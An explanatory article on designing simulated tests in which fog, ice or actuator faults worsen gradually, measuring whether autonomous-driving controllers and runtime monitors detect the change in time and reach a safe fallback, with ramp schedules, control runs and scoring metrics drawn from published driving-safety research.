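# Testing whether driving agents notice gradually worsening conditions and return to safe behaviour

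## What does such a test ask of a driving agent?

A gradual-degradation test is a simulated drive in which light, weather, tyre grip or sensor quality gradually worsens until the software driving the car can no longer drive safely. The test measures whether the software or an attached safety component detects the change in time and returns the car to safe behaviour by slowing, stopping or asking a person to take over. Engineers use simulators because a late response on a real road can kill someone. Cars on public roads face the same problem, and US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

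In one example run, a car drives along a simulated motorway at 90 km/h on a clear morning. Its learned controller is a driving policy that developers trained, by imitation of human drivers or by trial and error, to turn camera images into steering and speed. Every training image showed clear daylight. A few minutes into the drive, fog begins to form, and over the next ten minutes visibility falls from a kilometre to 50 metres. No single moment looks alarming, but by the end the controller is receiving images unlike any in its training data, and a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead.

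The difference between the training conditions and the present ones is a distribution shift. For a system that maps inputs $x$ to correct outputs $y$, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x,y).$$

Fog mostly changes the inputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classes it with snow and darkness as covariate shift, meaning that the images look different while the things they depict stay the same. Ice is a harder case because the road ahead may look exactly like a dry one, even though the same braking command produces a far longer stop. A component that checks only camera images would then miss the change.

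A monitor is a component that scores how unfamiliar or risky the situation is and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. The fallback is the safer behaviour that follows the alarm.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2018), the car industry's vocabulary standard, defines the operational design domain as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, including limits on weather, place and time of day. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The maker declares this domain. The declared conditions, the conditions in the training data and the conditions the controller can handle may all differ. The car in the fog might leave its declared domain at 300 metres of visibility but still drive well down to 100 metres. It might also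 start missing lane markings at 400 metres, while still inside the domain.

The minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. SAE International (2021) narrowed this to a "stable, stopped condition", either in the current lane or off the road. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objected that the definition is circular, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system reaches it. He proposed separating the *attainable* condition, the best the driving system can manage, from the *expected* one, the best that the road and the rest of the vehicle allow. In his example, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, so the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best available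 action, but it is still a failure of the driving system.

Fog makes that distinction harder to apply. An in-lane stop may be the most testers can expect if the fog is so thick that nobody could find the shoulder. But if a human driver could still see the shoulder and the controller can't because it wasn't trained on fog, testers should record that as a shortcoming of the controller.

### The timeline of a run

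Five moments structure the run. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Event | Minutes after onset | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0:00 | Fog begins to form; neither the controller nor the monitor receives any signal of it |
| Alarm | 5:00 | The monitor's score crosses its threshold |
| Competence limit | 7:30 | The fog reaches the density beyond which the controller fails more often than a stated rate, say one run in a hundred |
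| Latest safe switch | 8:30 | Last moment at which starting the fallback would still prevent the crash |
| Failure | 9:00 | The car hits the lorry if nothing intervenes |

Only the alarm comes from the system under test. Testers set the onset and can find the competence limit beforehand by running the controller many times at fixed fog densities. To find when the failure occurs, they run the test with the fallback switched off. They then repeat the run, starting the fallback earlier each time until it prevents the crash. In this example, the fallback needs thirty seconds to prevent the crash. The alarm comes five minutes after onset (the detection delay) and four minutes before the crash (the lead time).

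An alarm at 8:45 would be correct but useless, and an alarm before any fog has formed would be false. An alarm at 0:30 is harder to judge. There is fog by then, but the controller could have handled it for another seven minutes, and a car stopped on a motorway is itself a hazard.

The latest time at which the car can safely switch to its fallback depends on which fallback it has. SAE International's J3016 distinguishes driving from fallback and notes that a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. To pull onto the shoulder, the car has to find it. If it relies on the same camera as the controller, it may lose that option at 6:00, before the controller reaches its own competence limit, while braking in the lane stays available until 8:30. At level 3 of the J3016 scale, where a person must be ready to take over, the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds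 after it asks for help, so it must ask while the controller can still drive competently for that long.

The standard's diagrams of a domain exit show the system issuing the request as the vehicle approaches the boundary. The system can do this fairly easily when the boundary is the end of a motorway on a map, but in fog it has to infer where the boundary lies from sensors that the fog is degrading.

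### Noticing, deciding, acting

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should demonstrate that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state through a handover or a minimal risk condition. A gradual-degradation test focuses mainly on detection and the return to a safe state. Between these two steps, the agent must also judge whether the change it has detected matters.

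Stopping distance shows why. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². From 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, it needs

$$25 \times 0.5 + \frac{25^2}{2 \times 5} = 75 \text{ metres}.$$

When fog cuts visibility to 300 metres, every camera image already differs from the training data, but the car can still stop in time for a lorry it recognises. When visibility falls to 60 metres, the car can no longer stop in time at its original speed, however good its recognition. Slowing to 54 km/h cuts the stopping distance to 30 metres and restores the margin. A monitor that orders a full stop at 300 metres detects the fog but overestimates the danger.

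Much research on monitors tests only whether they notice unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data not always safe, and they would rather evaluate a monitor on how well it catches wrong predictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that there is no general rule that a larger distribution shift brings a larger risk. For the fog run, this is a reason to score the alarm against the competence limit. Scoring it against the presence of fog would reward a monitor that stops the car as soon as any fog appears.

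Acting can also fail on its own. A car may notice the fog, judge it correctly and then brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. An experiment that includes a detector but no fallback cannot reveal this kind of failure.

### Why slow change needs its own test

At twenty frames per second, ten minutes of thickening fog is 12,000 camera frames, and visibility falls by an average of about 8 centimetres per frame. A monitor that compares each frame with the previous one will detect almost no change, although the last frame looks nothing like the first. Comparing each frame with the training data avoids this problem, but someone must choose how large a difference should trigger the monitor. On a slow ramp (the schedule by which the condition worsens), the difference score may stay near that threshold for minutes.

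In a closed-loop test, errors can also build on each other, because the controller's actions determine what it sees next, as they do on a road. Suppose fog makes the controller misread the lane slightly. The car drifts towards the edge, the camera now views the road from an angle that was rare in training, and the next steering command is a little worse. Replayed video would include the fog but not the added error from drifting, because the controller's steering can't change the recording. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, counts states that a policy reaches after its own mistakes as a source of distribution shift, alongside changes in the world.

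In a closed loop, the agent's driving also affects whether it meets the hazards planned for the test. A car that slows in fog arrives late, and an oncoming vehicle on a fixed schedule may already have passed. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this problem closed-loop drift and addresses it by adjusting the surrounding traffic during the run. Without some such adjustment, an agent that missed the hazard by luck can finish with the same clean record as a cautious one.

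A driving agent may remain confident as its performance worsens, so its reported confidence is not a reliable substitute for a separate monitor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that under distribution shift, learned systems may perform poorly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". For example, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. Safety checks can have the same weakness. A check that relies on the vision system to judge whether the route is clear can fail silently along with it.

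### Caution from within, or an override from outside

The car in the fog can become safe in two ways. The controller may slow down on its own as the images get murkier, without raising an alarm or handing over control. Or an external monitor may observe the controller and switch to the fallback when the monitor's score gets too high. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) describes an external monitor that detects distribution shift in the prediction of road users' movements. Its experiments include running the monitor live in a simulator to flag failures of a planning policy.

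An external monitor records a time-stamped alarm, which makes noticing easy to score. It can also be added to a controller whose inner workings nobody understands. A controller that becomes more cautious without a monitor records no alarm, so testers have to infer from its driving whether it noticed the change. They can do this by repeating the drive without the fog and comparing speeds. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, uses such pairs, matching each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location. Even then, a lower speed is hard to interpret, because the fog may have caused an error that happened to slow the car and could as easily have sped it up.

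In both designs, testers need evidence that the agent drove normally in the clear minutes before onset, because an agent that always drives very slowly will get through the fog safely without having noticed anything.

### Where the test comes from

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a model trained on one distribution and used on another should often perform well on the new one, detect when it is performing badly, and ideally respond by acting conservatively or asking a human. They added that there may not be time to ask. Methods for deploying conservative policies under uncertainty already existed, but as far as they knew, nobody had combined them with methods for detecting the failure.

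A year later Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small experiment. In their "lava world", a grid of at most ten by ten cells, an agent must walk from its start to a goal without stepping into lava. It loses one point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trained on a single layout and was then tested on one where the bridge across the lava was one cell higher or lower. Two reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps and then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the test layout. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score about +40, and one that wandered safely until time ran out would score −100. In some runs the agent walked straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

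Leike and colleagues saw at least two ways to pass. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can learn from the start to keep as far from it as possible. The second strategy resembles the car that always crawls. Lava world also has no counterpart to a minimal risk condition, because the agent has nowhere to retreat to and loses a point for each step it stands still.

The change in this task is also abrupt, because the bridge moves between training and test and nothing shifts during an episode. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) illustrates the task with an agent that is trained in sunshine and tested in rain that has already started. Some recent driving research also keeps conditions fixed during each run. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests controllers in closed loop, with each run set in one combination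 of scene, season, weather, time of day and traffic, such as a snowy winter night in the country. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, separates static shifts, which testers configure before a run and hold constant, from runtime shifts, which arise while the robot is working. For a driving agent, fog that slowly thickens during a drive is a runtime shift.

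## How should the conditions be made to worsen?

To make fog thicken during a drive, testers have to change the simulated world while the car is moving. CARLA makes this easy for anything a camera can see. CARLA's *1st. World and client* guide describes a ready-made script that cycles the weather at an adjustable speed. The guide also warns that weather changes are visual only and do not affect the physics, so gradually increasing the rain makes the road look wetter without reducing its grip. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated driving scenes, reproduces CARLA's descriptions of the individual settings, which state that rain and puddles affect only the colour camera and that wind does not push the car.

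Testers who want a slippery road have to reduce the grip separately. CARLA has trigger boxes that act on the wheels, and it also lets testers alter a vehicle's physics during a run. A single box acts like a patch of ice with a sharp edge, so a gradual loss of grip requires either a row of boxes, each with lower friction than the last, or repeated small changes to the tyres.

### Choosing what gets worse

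Fading light, rain, fog and sensor noise change the controller's input. Ice, worn tyres and failing actuators (the motors that turn the wheels and apply the brakes) change how the car responds to commands, and may not affect the images. Denser traffic makes the task harder even when the view is clear and the car is working properly.

Whether a change makes conditions worse for a driving agent depends on its training data. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* tested steering networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. A change from day to night cut the success rate by 31% on average, while a change from night to day cut it by 67%. A test of a controller that learned to drive at night may therefore need to shift gradually from night to day.

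For some variables, testers can save effort by editing recorded video, for example by darkening the frames or adding sensor noise, and then checking how the steering output changes. Editing video doesn't work for grip. Suppose a recording shows a car braking from 90 km/h at 5 m/s² and stopping after 75 metres, including half a second of reaction time. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the same stop takes 325 metres. Every frame after the brake command would show the car in the wrong place, and the recording can't include the further commands the controller would have given in response to the longer slide. A steering motor that pulls to the left causes the same problem, because the recorded car never drifted left.

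Actuator faults therefore need a live simulation. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, used the nuPlan simulator to test five planners, programs that choose a car's path from the positions of surrounding road users. They added an error to every acceleration and steering command. In one version, the error was a fresh random draw at each step. In the other, it followed an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is random noise with a short memory:

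$$n_{k+1} = n_k - \theta\,\Delta t\,(n_k - m) + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,z_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the error at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $z_k$ is a new random number and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The term with $\theta$ pulls the error back towards its long-run average $m$, which Canevaro and colleagues set to zero. With $\theta$ at 2 per second, an error takes about half a second to fade, so it pushes the car the same way for several steps in a row, as a crosswind might.

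The table shows scores out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and rule-following at the strongest noise setting. Each score is an average over three random seeds, with the surrounding traffic replayed from recordings.

| Planner | Method | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
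| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Correlated noise harmed every planner more than independent noise did because it persisted over time, even though the equation implies that it was typically only about half as large at any instant. In one run, the Diffusion Planner drifted away from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred.

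Canevaro and colleagues think CaRL did well because the trial and error in reinforcement learning forces a planner to practise recovering from its own mistakes. That is plausible, but CaRL was the only planner of its kind in the comparison, and its training rewarded much the same things as the benchmark's score, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

The strength of this noise also stays constant throughout the run, so it is not a ramp. Testers could make it one by gradually raising $\sigma$ during the drive. They could also move $m$ slowly away from zero, so that the steering pulls a little harder to one side each minute.

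On real roads, several conditions often worsen together, and their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. In the VISTA experiments, light rain alone cut success by 7%, while moving from country to town and changing from day to night each cut it by 31%. The last two together cut it by 29%, perhaps because city lighting makes edges visible again. But changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81%.

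The controller's design also affected robustness. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, succeeded in 63% of runs with one changed condition, 56% with two and 49% with three. A version that used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, succeeded in 87% to 90% of runs in all three cases, but it needed more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving. A version that used features from the smaller CLIP model was nearly as robust and took about four times as long to run as the plain transformer.

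The seasonal figures need some caution because the study pools networks with different training sets. A change from autumn to spring cut success by 85%, while a change from summer to spring cut it by only 15%, but one autumn-trained network had learned from a single recorded drive, which may explain part of the gap. Each run also lasted less than seven seconds (200 steps at 30 frames per second). The results can help testers choose which conditions to combine, but they can't show how a controller copes while those conditions set in.

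Testers should gradually worsen each condition on its own before combining them. If fog and ice worsen together in the only degraded run and the alarm sounds, testers can't tell which one triggered it.

### Rate, shape and end level

Fog weakens light exponentially with distance. After $d$ metres, a dark object keeps a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast against the sky, where $\beta$ is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how thick the fog is. By a common convention, visibility $V$ is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains:

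$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.02, \qquad V = \frac{\ln 50}{\beta} \approx \frac{3.912}{\beta}.$$

Suppose testers raise the coefficient at a constant rate from 0.004 to 0.08 per metre over ten minutes. Visibility falls from 978 metres to 49, but most of the drop comes early. Visibility is down to 337 metres after one minute and 93 metres after five, and it falls by only five metres in the last minute.

The next table compares this fog ramp with two others that have the same starting and final visibility. Visibility falls by a fixed percentage each minute in one and by a fixed number of metres each minute in the other.

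| | Coefficient rises steadily | Visibility falls by a constant percentage | Visibility falls by constant metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility after 1 minute | 337 m | 725 m | 885 m |
| After 5 minutes | 93 m | 219 m | 513 m |
| After 7.5 minutes | 64 m | 103 m | 281 m |
| After 10 minutes | 49 m | 49 m | 49 m |
| Visibility reaches 75 m at | 6:20 | 8:34 | 9:43 |
| Time taken to fall from 100 m to 75 m | 103 s | 58 s | 16 s |

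The car needs 75 metres to stop from 90 km/h, so the alarm has to come before visibility falls below that distance. A monitor that needs thirty seconds of evidence could raise it between 100 and 75 metres on the first ramp, but would be too late on the last. All three ramps last ten minutes and run between the same two fog levels, so readers couldn't tell them apart from a report that gave only those facts.

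CARLA's fog setting runs from 0 to 100 and isn't in physical units. Testers who raise it steadily don't know which column of the table applies until they have measured visibility at a range of settings, for instance by placing dark targets at known distances.

Visibility in metres describes what a person can see, but a neural network may react differently. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to imitate CARLA's fog with a formula based on the same exponential law. The results matched CARLA's fog images fairly well, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the imitated fog than to CARLA's own.

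They also found that more fog isn't always harder for the network. They took pairs of images from the same spot, one clear and one at full fog, and blended them in every proportion. They then calculated how far each blend could push the network's steering from its clear-weather value. On a simulated city road, a network trained only in clear conditions had its largest average steering error at 41% fog, where it was 1.01 times the permitted value, compared with 0.69 times at full fog. With a low sun, the error was largest at 60% strength, at 1.87 times the permitted value, compared with 0.37 times at full strength. On a simulated motorway, full strength was always the worst single setting.

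A blended image is not the same as a scene with half as much fog, and Ghalan and colleagues haven't yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. The foggy laps of the city road used only full-strength fog, which doesn't fit well with their suggestion that the intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane on every one of those laps. Still, the calculation is a reason to test a controller at several points along the ramp rather than assume that the end is the hardest part.

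Testers could avoid some of these problems by defining the ramp in terms of difficulty. Press, Schneider and colleagues did this for image classification in *RDumb* (2023). They combined pairs of image corruptions, such as blur and noise, at severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. For each combination, they measured a standard network's accuracy on 5,000 images. They used these measurements to fade one corruption out and another in while keeping that network's accuracy close to a chosen value of 34%, 17% or 2%. They also varied the speed by showing 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

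Press and colleagues wanted difficulty to stay constant, whereas a degradation test needs it to rise, but the same kind of measurement works for both. Testers could run the controller at twenty fixed fog densities, record the failure rate at each, and then schedule the fog so that the failure rate climbs evenly. However, that schedule would be fitted to one controller, and testers have to give two controllers the same fog to compare them fairly.

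Difficulty even varies between tasks that use the same images. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues trained vision networks on clear daytime scenes from CARLA and tested them in other conditions. For a network that labels every pixel, the accuracy score fell from 83.6 in clear daylight to 62.4 in fog and 54.6 in rain. For one that finds objects such as cars and pedestrians, the score fell from 46.9 to 21.0 in fog but only to 41.3 in rain. The fog ramp would therefore be much harder than the rain ramp for a controller that relies on detecting vehicles, but the rain ramp might be harder for one that relies on pixel labels.

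SHIFT is among the few driving datasets with gradual changes. Its 4,850 CARLA sequences vary in cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density, but conditions stay fixed within 4,250 of them. In the other 600, the scene moves from clear daytime towards night, rain, fog or overcast sky and then back. Of these, 500 last 20 seconds, 80 last 200 seconds and 20 last 2,000 seconds. Conditions are worst at the midpoint, so the worsening takes about 10 seconds, 100 seconds or 17 minutes. Researchers can therefore test whether a method that catches a ten-second change also catches a very slow one.

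Returning to clear conditions is also useful because it can reveal damage that a test ending in darkness would miss. Sun and colleagues let a pixel-labelling network keep adjusting itself to the incoming frames. It got better at night scenes, but it didn't regain its original daytime accuracy when daylight returned.

Researchers can't use SHIFT to test control, however, because its sequences are recordings. They can run a monitor on the images and see whether it raises an alarm, but they can't find out whether slowing down would have prevented a crash.

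A simulator that lets the car leave the recorded path solves only part of this problem. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a recording made from a car omits whatever was hidden from that car's sensors. A planner that takes a different path may drive through space that looks empty only because a parked van blocked the recording car's view. The researchers used drone recordings for part of their benchmark to avoid such gaps.

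### Hiding the onset

If fog always begins three minutes into the run, a monitor that sounds an alarm at 3:30 on a timer will pass without detecting the fog. A learned monitor tuned on such runs may come to rely on the elapsed time, or on a landmark such as a bridge if the fog always starts there.

Testers can draw the onset time at random, with a constant chance per minute so that elapsed time gives no clue to when conditions will worsen. If they instead pick a moment evenly between minute 2 and minute 12, the chance that fog will start in the next minute rises the longer the sky stays clear. With a constant 10% chance each minute, fog begins after ten minutes on average, and about 12% of runs reach the twenty-minute mark without any and can serve as undegraded controls. The place on the route where fog begins should also vary, and the simulator's internal weather values must not reach the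 controller or the monitor.

Every run has to begin with some driving in clear conditions before they start to worsen. A monitor that averages its score over the past minute needs at least a minute of clear driving to establish a baseline.

### Ending on both sides of the competence limit

A set of tests needs some runs in which the fog thickens until the controller can't handle it and others in which it stays mild. The first few minutes shouldn't give the controller or monitor any clue to which kind of run it is. Without the mild runs, a monitor that stops the car at the first sign of mist would never be wrong. The runs with thick fog are needed to show whether the alarm comes in time.

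Finding the limit takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a hundred runs at a given fog density, testers need about 300 runs without a failure, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Checking ten densities this way could take 3,000 runs. Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps per condition. If laps vary at random, three laps without a failure are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%.

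The limit also depends on speed, so a value measured at 90 km/h doesn't apply once the car has slowed to 50 km/h. Testers should measure it both at the speed the controller normally chooses and at the speed the fallback would use.

### Leaving a way out

A run can't fairly test whether an agent returns to safe behaviour if no safe behaviour is possible. At the end of the fog ramp, visibility is 49 metres, and a car on a dry road can stop within that distance if it is travelling at about 71 km/h or less. If the road has become so slippery that the car can brake at only 1 m/s², the safe speed falls to about 34 km/h. At 90 km/h on that surface, the car needs 325 metres to stop, so it has to start slowing well before the fog is thickest. A combined fog and ice ramp can leave the car with no safe option minutes earlier than either ramp alone.

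To check that each run is survivable, testers can use a scripted driver that knows the ramp in advance and starts the fallback early enough. If this driver crashes, they should leave the run out of the pass rate or report it separately as a case where no monitor could have prevented the crash.

Other traffic can also leave the agent without a safe way to respond. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements and won't brake for a car that stops in front of them. In its reactive mode, a simple driving model controls them. Canevaro and colleagues found that this choice can change a planner's result considerably. In cities outside its training data, PLUTO scored 37 with replayed traffic and 63 with reactive traffic. In non-reactive mode, a stop in the lane could therefore look disastrous only because the lorry behind couldn't react to it.

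### Control runs

A matching drive without the fog shows how often the monitor raises an alarm in good conditions and how fast the controller normally drives. *AutoAgent0* (2026) evaluated a runtime monitor this way on 80 of Fail2Drive's matched route pairs. Tests on real vehicles can include the same check. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) drove its models in normal conditions before testing them with mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare.

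Matching two runs takes some care even in a simulator. CARLA runs on a game engine designed more for smooth graphics than for exact repetition. Ghalan and colleagues made laps repeatable by fixing the length of each time step, applying every steering command in the step in which it was issued, and turning off the background loading of fine texture detail. Without such measures, a difference between the foggy drive and the clear one may come from the software rather than the fog.

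Another control run worsens conditions to the same final level all at once. If a monitor raises an alarm within seconds when dense fog appears suddenly, but not during the ten-minute ramp, it can evidently detect a change of that size and missed the ramp because the change was slow. If it raises no alarm in either run, it can't detect fog at any speed, and a method that is better at catching slow changes may not help.

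The sudden jump can trigger the alarm, so testers should also start some runs in the dense fog. These runs are closest to what researchers already do. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies in CARLA that train controllers in mild weather settings and test them in harder ones, such as heavy rain or sunset. Sudden fog mainly tests detection, though. A car doing 90 km/h when visibility drops instantly to 49 metres may be unable to avoid a stopped lorry, so testers would learn little about the fallback from a crash.

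The remaining control is a change that alters the images without making the driving worse, so any alarm it triggers is false. Light cloud is a good candidate. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the object detector trained in clear daylight scored 47.4 under partly cloudy skies and 46.9 under clear ones. The harmless ramp should run at the same pace as the harmful one and, as far as possible, change the pixels by a similar amount. Otherwise a monitor could pass just by measuring how much the images change.

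Testers have to confirm that the change is harmless for the particular controller and road. On Ghalan and colleagues' motorway, the network trained in clear weather strayed at most 40 centimetres from the lane centre in full fog, within the 67 allowed. On the city road, a similar network, also trained only in clear weather, left its lane in fog on every lap. A tester who had assumed from the motorway laps that fog was harmless would have marked correct alarms on the city road as false.

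## What should be measured in each run?

Testers should log when the alarm sounds and what the car does afterwards. They also need to run the same drive with the fallback switched off, because they can't observe a crash that the fallback prevented. In the formulas below, $t_0$ is the onset, $t_A$ the alarm, $t_C$ the moment the ramp reaches the competence limit, $t_S$ the latest safe switch and $t_F$ the failure with the fallback off. A run is dangerous if that failure occurs.

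| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | Alarms in undegraded driving ÷ hours of undegraded driving |
| Missed detections | Dangerous runs with no alarm before $t_F$ ÷ all dangerous runs |
| Detection delay | $t_A - t_0$ |
| Degradation level at the alarm | The ramp's value at $t_A$, such as visibility in metres |
| Lead time | $t_F - t_A$ |
| Margin before the latest safe switch | $t_S - t_A$ |
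| Harm during the fallback | Fallbacks with a collision or other stated harm ÷ all fallbacks |
| Distance lost to early or needless stops | $\int_{t_A}^{t_C} (v_{\text{off}} - v_{\text{on}})\,dt$ |

In the last row, $v_{\text{off}}$ and $v_{\text{on}}$ are the car's speeds with the fallback off and on. If a mild run never reaches the competence limit, the integral continues to the end of the drive. When the car resumes its trip after a stop, testers can report the delay in arrival instead.

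A scraped bumper and a fatal crash count equally in the harm ratio, so testers should also log the impact speed, the hardest braking and the smallest gap to the vehicle behind.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes metrics for a monitor's safety benefit, the danger that remains despite it, and how much it reduces the system's availability. In the fog test, these could be the crashes prevented, the crashes that still happen and the distance lost. These totals are useful for comparing whole systems, but a remaining crash may follow either a late alarm or a badly executed stop, and testers can tell which only from the timings.

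### Counting false alarms

A tiny error rate per frame can still make a monitor unusable. At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 72,000 frames. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the frames are independent, the expected number is

$$72{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 7.2 \text{ false alarms per hour}.$$

Real frames are not independent. If sun glare keeps the score above the threshold for two seconds, 40 frames in a row are wrong but the car stops only once. If every false alarm lasted that long, the same error rate per frame would mean one needless stop about every five and a half hours.

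*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests monitors that estimate whether a planner's intended path will bring the car too close to another road user. It counts consecutive flagged frames as one event. With the threshold set to allow one false event every two minutes, the best monitor caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes in recorded drives, depending on the planner. At one false event every thirty seconds, it caught 71% to 84%.

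Xiong and colleagues note that their 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour. A monitor with no false alarms in 50 minutes could still have a true rate as high as 3.6 per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per hour takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one per hundred hours takes about 300 hours.

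### Finding the competence limit

For each fixed fog level $g$ used to find the competence limit, testers calculate

$$\hat{p}(g) = \frac{\text{failed runs at level } g}{\text{all runs at level } g}.$$

Testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a collision or leaving the lane. The limit is the lowest fog level at which the failure rate exceeds the stated rate. Testers should still check thicker fog, since Ghalan and colleagues calculated that steering errors can peak partway along the scale.

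Suppose the stated failure rate is 1% and testers drive 300 runs at each visibility level. The controller never fails at 200 metres, fails once at 150 metres, six times at 100 metres and 40 times at 75 metres. At 95% confidence, these runs show only that the controller is competent at 200 metres and not at 75. The observed rate crosses 1% between 150 and 100 metres, but one failure in 300 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%, and six are compatible with a rate as low as 0.9%. On the ramp where visibility falls by a constant percentage, it takes more than three minutes to drop from 200 metres to 75, so the time when the controller reaches its competence limit is uncertain by that much.

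*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) proposes a simple early version of this method, in which a driving system gives up control once its images have shifted too far from the training data. Sikar and Garcez took recorded frames from a small driving simulator and made every pixel brighter or darker by a fixed amount. They tried 241 shifts, from −120 to +120 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and compared a network's steering with that of a conventional controller. At +120, the network was clearly no longer steering properly, and +80 was borderline. They placed the limit between 40 and 80 and treated shifts of up to 40 in either direction as safe.

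On the road, the amount by which a car's images have shifted is unknown, so Sikar and Garcez also proposed a check the car could run. It compares the histogram of a new image, which counts how many pixels have each value, with that of a randomly chosen training image. If the histograms overlap by 0.40 or less, where 1 means they are identical, the system hands control to a person.

Their figures show how rough this check is. They list 20 pairs of images and compare each pair twice, once with the second image darkened and once with it brightened. When brightness shifted by 80, all 40 comparisons fell below 0.40, as intended. When it shifted by 40, which they considered safe, 14 of the 40 still fell below 0.40, so a car using this check would often hand over control needlessly.

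The study also measured steering error rather than how often a car fails. The frames were recordings, so a bad steering command never took the car off the road. Each shift stayed constant throughout a pass through the data, so there was no onset from which to measure detection delay. And because a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, an image of an empty lane and one of a blocked lane can get the same result from the check.

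### Finding the latest safe switch

To find the latest point at which switching to the fallback is still safe, testers can save the simulator's state every few seconds and start the fallback from each saved point. This avoids repeating the whole drive for every attempt. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robot arms, restarting from saved points 128,340 times. It counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more, but a car would need a much stricter standard.

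One controller failed in 66 runs. In 14 of them, there was at least one point from which the arm could recover by carrying on. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised the number to 34. The other 32 runs had no point from which either response would work, so an alarm could not have prevented those failures.

They then tested 20 of these failures with more restarts per point. In eight, the scripted movement's chance of success sometimes rose again after falling. The same could happen on a motorway, where a car might be able to pull onto the shoulder, lose that option on a bridge, and regain it on the other side. An alarm on the bridge would have a positive margin, but the fallback could still fail. Testers should therefore also run the fallback from the moment the alarm sounds.

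### Scoring three runs

Three invented runs share the earlier timeline, with the competence limit at 7:30, the latest safe switch at 8:30 and the crash at 9:00. Visibility falls by a constant percentage each minute. In the first run, the monitor raises the alarm almost immediately and the car stops safely on the shoulder. In the second, the alarm comes too late. In the third, the alarm comes in good time, but the car brakes so hard in its lane that the vehicle behind hits it.

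| | Early alarm | Late alarm | Timely alarm, dangerous stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 0:30 | 8:45 | 5:00 |
| Visibility at the alarm | 842 m | 71 m | 219 m |
| Lead time | 8:30 | 0:15 | 4:00 |
| Margin before the latest safe switch | 8:00 | −0:15 | 3:30 |
| Harm during the fallback | None | Hits the lorry | Hit from behind |
| Distance lost at 90 km/h | 10.5 km | 0 km | 3.75 km |

The distances are calculated as if each stop were immediate. The late alarm has a positive lead time but a negative margin, because the fallback takes thirty seconds and only fifteen remain. Braking may still reduce the impact speed, which is another reason to log it.

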